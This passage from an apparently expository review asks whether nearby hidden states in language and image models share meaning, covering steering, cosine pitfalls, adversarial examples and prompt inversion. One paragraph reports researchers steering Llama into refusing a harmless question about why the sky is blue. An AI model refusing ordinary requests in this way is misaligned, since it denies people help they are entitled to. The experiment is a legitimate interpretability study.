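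They acknowledge that plateaus could have another cause, such as a general robustness that pulls unusual states back towards ordinary ones. They add that a high *p* isn't enough to identify a concept, because a preliminary search for directions with high values found some that didn't otherwise behave like concepts. Still, the plateaus they found in Gemma-2-9B suggest that the exception Janiak and colleagues reported doesn't extend to every Gemma model and every kind of change.

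*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial hidden states by summing entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and found that they lacked the plateaus that surround real ones. If a real hidden state were just a sum of these entries, a suitable sum should behave like a real state. Either the dictionary leaves out something the model depends on, or the combinations were unlike those in real text.

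### Steering from one region to another

Plateaus could partly explain why steering is unreliable. If states lie at different distances from the nearest boundary, adding a fixed vector will move some across a boundary and leave others on the same plateau, where the output barely changes. It could also move a state too far.

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a steering method. They rotate a hidden state in small steps, pass each rotated state through a few layers and measure how quickly the result changes. The result changes slowly around real states, and between two real states there is usually a ridge where it changes quickly. Artificial states with the same average and variances as real ones mostly had no ridge between them, so those statistics alone don't explain the ridges.

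The team tested the method by making Llama 3.1 8B switch from English to Chinese. The steering vector was the difference between the average hidden states for Chinese and English Wikipedia text. For each state, the method chose the strength that would move it to the slowest point of the neighbouring region. The table shows the share of next tokens that were clearly Chinese or clearly not, for 10,000 positions in ordinary web text. The remaining tokens were neutral, such as punctuation.

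| How the strength was chosen | Chinese | Not Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Vector as computed | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Best fixed strength on Wikipedia text | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Separately for each state, from the regions | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Separately for each state, from the output itself | 82.4% | 3.9% |

Most of the improvement came from tuning one fixed strength. Using the regions raised the share of Chinese tokens by about three more percentage points on web text, and only about one on Wikipedia text. But the method set these strengths without using the output, so the regions must carry some information about what the model will do.

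Finlayson and colleagues changed a whole answer from Llama 3 8B Instruct by moving a single hidden state. They asked the model "Why is the sky blue?" and shifted the state for the first token of its reply into the region for refusals. The model refused to answer, and the states for the following tokens fell into the refusal region without further steering.

Regions can explain why a vector has no effect, or too strong an effect, on some inputs. They don't as easily explain why steering moved the scores the wrong way on a third of Braun's test questions. It seems more likely that the vector for those questions mixes in other concepts, or that its direction detects a behaviour without promoting it.

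## Comparing distance between hidden states with similarity of meaning

The experiments on plateaus measured how much the distance between hidden states affects the output. To find out whether nearby states also have similar meanings, researchers need a separate measure of similarity in meaning, which they can get from the model's answers or from people's ratings.

### Asking a model which words are related

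Schiekiera and colleagues measured similarity of meaning using the models' own answers. They gave eight language models, each with 7 to 14 billion parameters, two tasks from psychology about 5,000 common English nouns, running more than 17.5 million trials in total.

In the *forced-choice* task, the model gets a cue word such as "dog" and 16 other nouns, and picks the two most similar or closely related to the cue. Over 313 trials, the cue appears once with each of the other 4,999 nouns. In the *free-association* task, the model gets only the cue and lists five words it associates with it. The model did this 126 times per cue, with random variation, so both tasks gave slightly over 600 responses per cue.

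Two nouns count as similar if they get similar responses. Each cue has a row of counts, one for each possible response. The team reduced the weight of responses that are common across all cues, then took the cosine between each pair of rows. "Dog" and "wolf" can therefore count as similar even if the model never picks one as a response to the other.

Because a word's hidden state depends on the surrounding text, the team extracted it in four ways:

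- the average over 50 web sentences containing the word
- the state in the question "What is the meaning of the word dog?"
- the state in the instructions for the forced-choice task
- the state in the instructions for the free-association task

They subtracted the average state for all the nouns from each noun's state, calculated the cosines at each layer, and compared them with similarities from the two tasks, FastText (a set of fixed word vectors), BERT, and the hidden states of the other seven models. The table gives averages over models, layers and extraction methods.

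| Hidden-state similarity compared with | Correlation | Neighbour overlap, *k* = 5 | Neighbour overlap, *k* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' hidden states | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| FastText | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Free association | 0.18 | 0.18 | below 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

An overlap of 0.20 means that, on average, one of a noun's five nearest neighbours is the same in both tables. Random neighbours would give an overlap of 0.001 at *k* = 5 and 0.04 at *k* = 200, so the match is far better than chance. The match is still loose, because a correlation of 0.43 accounts for only about 18% of the variation in hidden-state similarity. Some of the mismatch probably comes from the task, since the model has to pick two words even when none of the 16 is related to the cue.

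The two tasks are almost equally good at finding a word's five nearest neighbours, but forced choice does much better over all pairs. The number of different responses can explain this. In free association, each cue got only about 22 different words on average, so most pairs of unrelated nouns share hardly any responses and have a similarity near zero. In forced choice, each cue selects about 600 of the 4,999 nouns, and two cues would share about 75 even if the selections were random. Forced choice can therefore distinguish weakly related pairs from completely unrelated ones. Schiekiera and colleagues also attribute the gap to the sparse responses in free association.

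Much of what forced choice captures is common to all the models. A regression using FastText, BERT and the other models' hidden states explained 56.9% of the variance in hidden-state similarities for words it had not seen. Adding similarities from the forced-choice and free-association tasks raised this to 58.7%. But the responses differ between models. A classifier identified which of the eight models a word's forced-choice similarities came from with 99.96% accuracy, compared with 58.7% for free association and 12.5% for guessing.

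This study measures agreement between a model's hidden states and its own behaviour. A model that treated unrelated words as similar in both would score well, even if no person thought the words were similar. The forced-choice instructions also combine resemblance with association. Their example answer for "dog" is "cat, leash", which includes an animal that resembles a dog and an object used with one.

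### The effect of layer and prompt

The correlation with forced choice was 0.46 for states taken from either set of task instructions, 0.43 for the question about meaning and 0.35 for the average over 50 sentences. The best layer was about 30% of the way through the network for the three short prompts, but about 72% of the way through for the averaged sentences. Averaging mixes a word's different senses and topics, which may explain the lower correlation.

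Differences between models were larger. The mean correlation across layers ranged from 0.08 for Qwen2.5-7B with averaged sentences to 0.55 for Gemma-2-9B with the forced-choice instructions. Researchers could therefore report a strong or a very weak link between nearness and meaning, depending on the model and prompt they chose.

Probe results also depend on method. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) trained linear probes for 58 properties of words in ten models. The layer where a property was easiest to read depended on how they extracted the hidden states, and was rarely the last. Properties of the word itself tended to peak in earlier layers than properties related to emotion or experience.

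The best layer also depends on what the network was trained to do. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) examined which images are neighbours at each layer. In a 152-layer network trained to classify photographs, neighbours came to share a class mostly within a few layers near the output. In iGPT, which learned to generate images without labels, neighbours shared a class in the middle of the network.

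### Comparing hidden states with human ratings

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, compared hidden states with people's judgements. They gave Llama 3 70B a list of descriptions, each followed by the word it describes, and then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite". They took the hidden state from which the model would produce "moon" as its representation of the concept. Using a description avoids the ambiguity of words such as "bat".

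The first test used SimLex-999, a collection of word pairs that people have rated for similarity. *Rethinking Word Similarity* (2025) notes that these ratings measure similarity, whereas other collections also give high scores to words that are related but not similar. With 72 example descriptions, the rank correlation between hidden-state similarity and the ratings was 0.776, compared with 0.464 for FastText.

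This is much higher than the 0.43 for forced choice, but the numbers aren't comparable. Xu and colleagues used a larger model and supplied a definition of each concept. SimLex also consists of selected pairs, whereas most random pairs of nouns are barely related, so there is less variation in their similarity to predict.

In the second test, people saw photographs of three objects at a time and chose the odd one out. The odd one out for the model was the object outside the pair with the most similar hidden states.

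| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% |
| FastText | 43.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 52.4% |
| Estimated limit, because people disagree | 67.7% |

The language model scored a little over halfway between guessing and the limit. It did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture, which is plausible for a model trained only on text. The same hidden states placed 90.6% of objects in the category people had assigned them to, so they match people's broad categories better than their finer judgements.

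*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in more than 40 models. The study used 1,049 items from classic psychology experiments in which people had rated how typical each item was of its category. For example, a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. When the researchers grouped the items by their vectors, the groups matched the human categories with a score of about 0.55 (0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match) at the best layer.

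But the cosine between an item and its category's name predicted typicality poorly. For the word vectors at the models' input, its rank correlation with the ratings was below 0.2 in most models, though it reached 0.38 in BERT. The correlation was even lower in the layers that best separated the categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that the models lose fine distinctions in meaning. This evidence is limited because comparing "robin" with the single word "bird" is only one way to measure typicality, and a model could encode typicality along a direction that hardly affects the cosine.

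For longer texts, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared 500 pairs of model responses. The similarity between the two embeddings in a pair (vectors that each represent a whole text) correlated at 0.417 with people's judgements of shared meaning.

Human ratings are not a perfect standard either. *Rethinking Word Similarity* reports that when two people rated the same 3,000 word pairs for relatedness, the correlation between their ratings was only 0.68. The psychologist Amos Tversky raised a more fundamental objection in 1977, arguing that human similarity judgements break the mathematical rules for distances (recounted in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, 2025).

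The direct distance between two points can't exceed the length of a detour through a third, but judgements of similarity can break this rule. The moon resembles a lamp because both give light, and it resembles a ball because both are round. If the moon is close to both, the lamp and the ball have to be fairly close to each other, yet they have little in common. No arrangement of points could reproduce such judgements exactly, because people compare each pair in a different respect, while a distance between hidden states combines all respects with fixed weights.

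### Why raw cosines mislead

A cosine similarity of 0.5 between two hidden states can be high in one model and low in another. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, took the last hidden state for each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The average cosine between different passages was about 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but about 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026), the average cosine between random pairs was between 0.86 and 0.99 in several multilingual models.

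The usual cause is a large component that all the states share. Suppose each state is the sum of a shared vector of length 1 and an individual part of length *r*, and the individual parts are perpendicular to the shared vector and to each other. The dot product of two states is then 1 and each has a squared length of 1 + *r*², so

cosine = 1 / (1 + *r*²).

An average cosine of 0.2 means the individual parts are twice as long as the shared vector, and 0.8 means they are half as long. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measured the ratio of individual to shared length for the average states of different words in GPT-2. The ratio was around 0.8 in the early and middle layers and 0.3 in the last layer, which would correspond to average cosines of 0.61 and 0.92.

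*Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an extreme case in Mamba, a language model that reads text one step at a time and updates an internal state as it goes. The final states for ten sentences on unrelated topics, including cats and quantum mechanics, had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. Averaging the model's outputs over each sentence instead gave a mean cosine similarity of only 0.453. The small differences between the final states may still carry useful information.

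Subtracting the average can change which states count as neighbours. In the example below, unit 1 has the same value for every word, unit 2 reflects how strongly the word relates to animals, and unit 3 reflects how strongly it relates to music.

| Word | Hidden state | Cosine with "pet" | Cosine after subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| pet | (10, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| tiger | (10, 3, 0) | 0.982 | 1.00 |
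| tune | (10, 0, 1) | 0.990 | 0.00 |
| invoice | (10, −4, −1) | 0.883 | −0.97 |

The average state is (10, 0, 0). By cosine similarity, "pet" is closest to "tune" before the average is subtracted. Afterwards it is closest to "tiger", because "pet" and "tiger" differ from the average in the same direction. Subtraction leaves the Euclidean distances unchanged, at 1.41 between "pet" and "tune" and 2 between "pet" and "tiger". When the shared component is large, ranking pairs by raw cosine gives almost the same order as ranking them by Euclidean distance, whereas centred cosines compare only the directions in which words differ from the average.

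Centring matters less for some analyses. A correlation doesn't change if one adds the same amount to every cosine, so representational similarity analysis can work even when all the cosines are high. When Schiekiera and colleagues repeated their regression without centring, it still explained 50.3% of the variance, compared with 58.7% with it. Centring can't help if an easy concept accounts for most of the variance, because that concept will still dominate the cosines.

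Text length can raise cosines too. Researchers often represent a text by averaging the hidden states of its tokens, the words or pieces of words the model reads. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) points out that averaging leaves the shared component unchanged, while the individual parts partly cancel. If the parts are independent, averaging over *n* tokens divides *r*² by *n*. Two unrelated texts whose single tokens have an expected cosine of 0.2 would then have a cosine of about 0.71 with 10 tokens each and 0.96 with 100. Tokens in real texts share a topic, so their individual parts cancel less completely, but when long and short texts are compared, differences in cosine could still reflect length rather than meaning.

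The shared component is not necessarily a defect in the model. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) describes the view that a narrow cone reflects a useful concentration of information in a few directions. The mistake is to read the cosine as a percentage of shared meaning.

### Close in cosine, different in information

Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, asked whether vectors with high cosine similarity hold the same linguistic information. They represented each sentence in three ways: as the average of its tokens' hidden states, the state of a special token that the model adds at the start, and the state of one random token. They used four models from the BERT family and measured the cosines on 1,000 sentences from each of six languages.

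They then trained linear classifiers on each kind of vector for 216 tasks in grammar, meaning, discourse and reasoning. The table gives the scores for one task, which tests whether words such as "this" and "these" agree with their nouns.

| Model | Average of tokens | Start token | Random token |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.664 | 0.336 | 0.514 |
| DeBERTa | 0.974 | 0.898 | 0.678 |
| Electra | 0.973 | 0.918 | 0.809 |

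In RoBERTa, the three vectors for a sentence (the start token's, a random token's and the average) had high cosine similarity but very different scores. In DeBERTa and Electra, the start token's vector was almost perpendicular to the average but scored similarly, while the random token's vector was close to the average but scored much worse.

A shared component could produce both results. Suppose *x* is a number between −1 and 1 that encodes the agreement, and the three vectors are as follows.

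| Vector | Value |
|---|---|
| Average of tokens | (10, 0, *x*) |
| Start token | (0, 10, *x*) |
| Random token | (10, 0, 0) |

The first two vectors have a cosine of less than 0.01, but unit 3 encodes the agreement in both. The first and third have a cosine above 0.99, although the third contains no information about agreement. Subtracting from each vector the average for its kind over many sentences would make the first two identical.

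A second experiment fits this explanation. Nastase and Merlo trained a small network on one kind of vector to find sentences with the same pattern of phrases, then tested it on the other kinds. With Electra, the network worked about equally well on the vectors it was trained on and on others nearly perpendicular to them, so both must encode the information in much the same way. The test did not work well with DeBERTa, where the network had trouble finding the patterns at all.

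Nastase and Merlo conclude that cosine is too shallow to detect shared linguistic features. Their results support this for plain cosines between different kinds of vector. The results are weaker evidence about whether two sentences with nearby vectors mean similar things, because the study compared three vectors for the same sentence. The classifier also scored 0.336 on several different tasks when given RoBERTa's start token, which suggests that it learned nothing from that token on those tasks.

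### Distance along a curved set

Even when a set of hidden states varies in only one concept, cosine may not match the distance between its values. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, studied concepts with a natural distance of their own, such as the number of days between two dates. They assume that the states for such a concept form a continuous curve or surface. They also assume that for nearby values, the cosine depends only on the distance *d* between them:

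cosine = *g*(*d*²),

where *g* decreases from 1 as *d* grows from 0. The function can otherwise be unknown, and the relation may fail completely for values that are far apart.

Path lengths along the curve then match distances in the concept.

1. Scale all the states to length 1. The squared straight-line distance between two of them is then 2 − 2 × cosine.
2. For a very small *d*, the cosine is approximately 1 + *g*′(0)*d*², where *g*′(0) is the slope of *g* at zero, a negative number. The straight-line distance is therefore approximately *d* × √(−2*g*′(0)).
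3. Any path along the curve consists of many such small steps. Every step has the same scaling factor, so the length of the whole path equals the distance travelled through the concept's values times that factor.

For example, the months of the year can be placed 30 degrees apart on a flat circle of radius 1. The cosine similarity between two months is cos *θ*, where *θ* is the angle between them, and it keeps falling until they are six months apart. Cosine similarity ranks pairs of months correctly by how far apart they are in time, but straight-line distance is not proportional to time. As the separation grows from three months to six, the distance along the circle doubles, while the straight-line distance grows only from 1.41 to 2.

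Now bend the circle into more dimensions by giving the month at angle *θ* the state

(cos *θ*, sin *θ*, cos 2*θ*, sin 2*θ*) / √2.

The months still form a single closed loop in calendar order, but the cosine between two of them is now (cos *θ* + cos 2*θ*)/2.

| Months apart | Cosine, flat circle | Cosine, bent loop | Distance along bent loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.66 |
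| 3 | 0.00 | −0.50 | 2.48 |
| 4 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.31 |
| 5 | −0.87 | −0.18 | 4.14 |
| 6 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 4.97 |

On the bent loop, January is as close to July as it is to March in both cosine and straight-line distance. The distance along the loop is still proportional to the number of months between two dates. Cosine is reliable for adjacent months, and adding up these short steps gives the longer distances.

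A network might bend the loop because a linear readout can then recover more properties. On the flat circle, any weighted sum gives January and July opposite values, so it can't be high for both. On the bent loop, the third unit is positive for January and July and equally negative for April and October. Modell and colleagues make the same argument for numbers on a line, where extra dimensions let a linear readout compute squares and higher powers. Making more properties of a concept linearly readable can therefore weaken the link between cosine and distance.

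To test the theory, Modell and colleagues linked each state to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route between states through these links. For the dates of the year in an embedding model from OpenAI, the route lengths correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between dates. The cosines followed the number of days only over short distances. Colours formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel, but the route lengths matched distances around the wheel less closely.

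Their only test of distances between hidden states inside a language model used the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2. The years lay along a curve in almost perfect order, but recent years were further apart than early ones. When the team replaced each year with log(2019 − year), the distances between years had a correlation of 0.99 with the distances along the curve (GPT-2 came out in 2019). On this scale, the step from 1990 to 1999 is nearly five times as long as the step from 1900 to 1909. The team chose the scale after ordinary calendar years had failed to fit, so the close fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

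The method is also sensitive to noise. If each month on the bent loop is linked to its two nearest neighbours, the route from January to July has six steps and a length of 4.78, close to the true 4.97. With three neighbours, March, November and July tie as January's third-nearest neighbour, and a direct link to July would shorten the route to 1.41. Modell and colleagues report that they often had to remove such false links by hand.

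Researchers also have to isolate a concept before they can measure its curve. Modell and colleagues isolated years with a sparse autoencoder, and dates and colours by keeping only the few directions of greatest variance. The directions they dropped often had clear structure too, probably because dates and colours differ in more than their position on a circle.

The theorem is about continuous paths, so it doesn't apply to concepts whose values are separate points. Gupta and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B has no hidden states in the gaps between weekdays. One can still add up the day-to-day distances from Monday to Thursday, but there are no intermediate states to show that this route follows a curve the model uses.

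## Inputs built to separate nearness from meaning

Correlations with human ratings describe typical words and objects, but two unrelated inputs could still have almost the same hidden state. Some researchers search for such inputs directly. This is easy with images, because they can change every pixel by a tiny amount. Text only changes in whole tokens, so researchers studying language models have instead asked which kinds of prompt must end up with nearby states.

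### Early results on images

This line of work began with image classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took ordinary pictures and searched for the smallest change that would make a network give each one a chosen wrong label. The search minimises

error on the wrong label + *c* × squared size of the change,

where *c* sets how heavily the size of the change counts. The changes it found were too small for people to notice.

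Many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large effect. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a list of 150,528 numbers. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights of equal size but mixed signs. If every number moves slightly in whichever direction raises the sum, all the contributions add up. If the numbers move by the same amount in random directions, most contributions cancel, and the total change is typically smaller by a factor of √150,528, or about 388. Real networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that they are close enough to linear to have this weakness.

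Szegedy and colleagues also found no difference between single units in the higher layers and random combinations of those units, using several methods to analyse what each responds to. The rotation experiment on AlexNet in *Network Dissection* later suggested that they do differ.

### Matching another image's hidden state

A wrong label doesn't require a strange hidden state, since a small step across a boundary is enough. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, therefore targeted the hidden state itself. They took a source image *s* and an unrelated guide image *g*, and searched for an image *x* that would

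minimise ‖*φ*(*x*) − *φ*(*g*)‖², subject to |*x*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ| < *δ* for every pixel value *i*,

where *φ* gives the hidden state at a chosen layer. In other words, *x* has to look like the source but have the hidden state of the guide. The limit *δ* was usually 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, which left hardly any visible trace.

The search worked for almost any pair of images. In one test with 100 random pairs, the network never gave the altered image the source's label, and it gave the guide's label 95% of the time, although the search didn't use labels. The altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours in 71% to 91% of pairs, depending on the network. The new states also looked typical. Sabour and colleagues fitted a flat surface through some of the guide's real neighbours, and the altered image's state lay about as close to it as one would expect for a natural image's state.

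These images are a problem for reading meaning from directions as well as from distances. In the earlier example of language and truth, nearby states differed in truth, but a linear probe could still detect the difference. A probe can't do that here, because its outputs for two states can differ by at most the length of its weight vector times the distance between the states. If the states nearly coincide, so do the outputs, and a probe that correctly detects a dog in the guide image will also detect one in the altered photograph of a car.

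The match is specific to one network. On average, other networks misclassified 54% of the altered images, but usually not as the guide's class.

*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) found a similar shift in images that researchers had altered only to change the network's label. Most of these images' hidden states were close to those of real images from the wrong class. The paper concludes that the states are "not robust distributed codes of visual concepts".

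The added patterns may still carry meaning. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the changes computed for many networks, and in one example frog-like shapes emerged. *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (2021) used a different attack, which pushes many images at once towards one category, and also produced patterns people could recognise. If this is generally true, the altered image does contain some of the guide's content, but so faintly that people ignore it while the network weights it heavily. The network's measure of similarity would still differ from ours, but it would be less arbitrary than the matched pairs suggest.

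### Training that narrows the gap

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, repeated the matching experiment on the last hidden layer of ResNet-50. They set no limit on how much the pixels could change, but the altered image usually still looked like the source when its hidden state nearly matched the target's.

They then tried the same search on networks that had gone through *adversarial training*. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to minimise the average error on the training images. Adversarial training minimises

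the average over images of the largest error that any change of size up to *ε* can cause.

At each step, the training algorithm searches for the most damaging small change to each image, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the changed image correctly. This should make the network rely less on patterns that a small change could add or remove. The remaining patterns take large changes to the pixels to add or remove, and people can generally see these patterns.

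With the adversarially trained network, the search produced images that looked like the target, whichever source image it started from. This also held when the target belonged to none of the training classes, and when the search started from random noise. Nearby states therefore tended to correspond to similar-looking images, at least among the images this search could find.

The robust network's resistance extends well beyond the changes used in training, so it is not a trivial consequence of training that explicitly stops small changes from having large effects. Engstrom and colleagues checked this by limiting how far the altered image could move from the source. The ordinary network's state came close to the target's within a small limit, while the robust network's state did so only when the limit was far larger than the *ε* used in training.

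A more serious worry is that a failed search doesn't prove that no matching pair exists. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) describe several defences from 2018 that worked only because they hid the gradients that attackers follow, and other attacks soon got past them. Hidden gradients probably don't explain the failure here, because the same search did reach the target's state once it could change the picture enough. Adversarial training also slightly lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

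The units of the robust network were easier to interpret too. When Engstrom and colleagues changed an image to activate one unit as strongly as possible, the same recognisable pattern appeared from different starting images. With the ordinary network, the results usually looked meaningless. Robust training may therefore help both to make nearby hidden states similar in meaning and to separate concepts, though the evidence that it separates concepts is mostly pictures that the team judged by eye.

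### Image models in 2025 and 2026

Newer image models learn from far more data, and many learn from captions or without labels, but they remain easy to mislead. CLIP, for example, gives pictures and captions vectors in a shared space, so that a picture lies near a caption that fits it. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) compared ordinary pictures with versions altered to fool a classifier. CLIP's vectors shifted clearly, even when people couldn't see the difference, and the paper uses this shift to detect altered images. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) presents an attack that disrupts the vectors of CLIP and similar models and doesn't require knowing how the models will be used.

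The closest recent equivalent to Sabour and colleagues' experiment uses models that estimate where a photograph was taken. Such a model compares the photograph's vector with stored vectors for known places and returns the location of the nearest one. *Defending from GeoLocalization through Adversarial Road Trips* (Niccoli, Becattini and Seidenari, 2026) describes a way to protect people's privacy by making small changes to a photograph that move its vector towards a chosen false location. A direct search towards that location can get stuck, so the method tries many intermediate locations and keeps the most promising. The altered photographs also misled two other models that the method had no access to.

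Adversarial training is hard to apply to many current systems. *Dithering Defense* (2026) gives the example of PaliGemma, which combines a language model with an image network whose weights stay fixed. Making the image network robust would mean retraining the whole system. The paper's method instead reduces the number of colour levels in the image before the network processes it. This may remove some of the added pattern, but it doesn't change how the model arranges its hidden states.

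### Prompts whose states converge

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, proved that some different prompts get almost the same hidden state in a language model. They compared a prompt with a copy that repeats the last token once more. Assuming that the influence of a token's position fades to zero with distance, the last-layer states at the end of the two prompts become arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer. They call this *representational collapse*.

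1. At each layer, attention gives the last position a weighted average of the vectors for all the tokens so far. The weights add up to 1. Because the scores that determine them are bounded, no single token can keep a large weight in a very long prompt.
2. One more copy of the last token therefore changes the average less and less.
3. The layer adds this average to the last position's own vector. Both prompts end in the same token, so that vector is the same for both.
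4. The rest of the layer is continuous, so close inputs give close outputs. The same argument then applies to the next layer.

In a simple example, the token "0" has the value 0, the token "1" has the value 1, and the final state is the last token's value plus the unweighted average of all the values in the prompt. The shorter prompt has *n* tokens, all "0" except for a final "1", and the longer prompt adds another "1" at the end. Many language models store numbers in a 16-bit format called bf16, in which the representable numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.008 apart.

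| *n* | State with one final 1 | State with two final 1s | The two states in bf16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.100 | 1.182 | 1.102 and 1.180 |
| 100 | 1.010 | 1.020 | 1.008 and 1.023 |
| 1,000 | 1.001 | 1.002 | 1.000 and 1.000 |

The exact states always differ, but for *n* = 1,000 their stored values are equal, so no later part of the network could distinguish the prompts.

Barbero and colleagues tested this on Gemma 7B by asking how many ones were in each of two sequences, one of which had a single extra 1. They measured the largest difference between the two last-layer states. At around 50 digits, that difference was already close to the smallest the number format could represent. The states converged more slowly when the digits before the final ones varied. In a copying task, putting a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

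Whether these prompts are similar in meaning depends on the standard used. Most people would call a row of 50 ones and a row of 51 ones very similar, so by that standard the states are rightly close. But the question has a different correct answer for each row, and the model can give both answers only if the states differ somewhat.

The theorem depends on its assumption about positions. Barbero and colleagues give an example in which two sets of attention scores alternate in opposite order (1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 1), and the resulting weights remain different however long the sequences get. Another way of encoding position might therefore avoid the collapse.

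The theorem also doesn't cover every failure on long, repetitive prompts. Gemini 1.5, a 2024 model, was asked to report the last digit of a row of ones that ended in a zero, and it started answering "one" at about 300 digits. It did better when the zero came first. A row that ends in 0 and a row that ends in 1 have different last tokens, so step 3 of the proof fails. Barbero and colleagues explain this case by counting routes. Information moves only forwards through the prompt, so an early token can reach the final state through many intermediate positions, while the last token can reach it only through its own position. With three layers and five tokens, the first token has 15 routes and the last has one. The route count gives only an upper limit on each token's influence, so the explanation is plausible but not proven.

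### Different prompts, different states

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely have different last-token states, which seems to suggest the opposite. (A function is *injective* if it never gives two inputs the same output.) The proof holds the prompts fixed and varies the weights.

1. Pick two different prompts and consider the squared distance between their states as a function of the network's weights. Every part of the network is *analytic*, a strong form of smoothness, so this function is analytic too.
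2. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a vanishingly thin set, one with no volume. For example, (*w*² − *w*)² is zero only at *w* = 0 and *w* = 1, and a randomly chosen *w* has no chance of being exactly either.
3. The distance isn't zero everywhere, because one can always choose weights that separate the two prompts. If they first differ at the fifth token, for instance, an attention head can copy that token's information to the end.
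4. Random starting weights therefore miss the thin set with probability 1. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of possible weights, but it can't flatten the region into a set with no volume, so training doesn't create a match either.
5. There are finitely many prompts up to a given maximum length, so this holds for all pairs at once.

The theorem assumes exact real numbers and excludes functions with a corner, such as ReLU.

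Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts drawn from 100,000 samples of web text, encyclopedia articles and code. No two prompts had the same state in any model. The table shows the smallest distance they found at three depths.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
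| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |

(A separate comparison in the same paper gives 1.274 for Llama's last layer, so the exact values need some caution.)

Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered the original text from the hidden states. Given the states at every position in some layer, one can try different first tokens until one reproduces the first state, then do the same for the second token, and so on. A faster version that uses gradients to choose which tokens to try recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 without an error. This is a privacy concern for anyone who stores hidden states. Nikolaou and colleagues also conclude that a probe's failure to find a concept can't mean that the information is missing. That is right in principle, but the information may lie in differences so small or so tangled that neither a probe nor the later layers can use it.

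Giving different inputs different states is a much weaker property than placing inputs with similar meanings near each other. A library that numbers its books in order of arrival gives each one a different number, but books with neighbouring numbers may have nothing in common. The theorem also applies to randomly initialised networks, which have not yet learned anything about meaning.

### How far apart the states are

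von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, therefore measured how much room there is between states. The *margin* of a set of prompts is the smallest distance *m* between any two of their states. If every state moves by less than *m*/2, no two of them can meet. A larger shift could bring the closest pair together at their midpoint.

The margin *m* determines how coarsely states can be rounded without risking collisions. Rounding each of *d* units to the nearest multiple of a step size moves a state by at most √*d* times half the step, so no two states can collide if the step is smaller than *m*/√*d*. With 4,096 units and a margin of 0.62, any step below about 0.01 rules out collisions.

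The experiments used LLaMA-3 and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and ordinary English text. Von Strauss measured each prompt's distance to its nearest neighbour and reported the 1st percentile, divided by the average length of the hidden-state vectors, so that the result didn't depend on a single extreme pair. This margin stayed fairly stable as the prompts grew from 16 to 512 tokens. No prompts collided at full precision or after the hidden states were rounded to 8 bits. At 4 bits, which allows only about 16 values per unit, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the model's weights rather than its hidden states.

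A second measure did shrink as prompts got longer. It divides the distance between two states by the number of positions where the prompts' tokens differ, and von Strauss takes the decline as a sign that long prompts are harder to separate. But the pairs were random, and two unrelated texts differ at almost every position, so going from 16 to 512 tokens would cut this ratio about 32-fold even if the distances didn't change. We can't infer from this measure how far the state moves when someone edits one token of a long prompt.

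### Why the theorems are compatible

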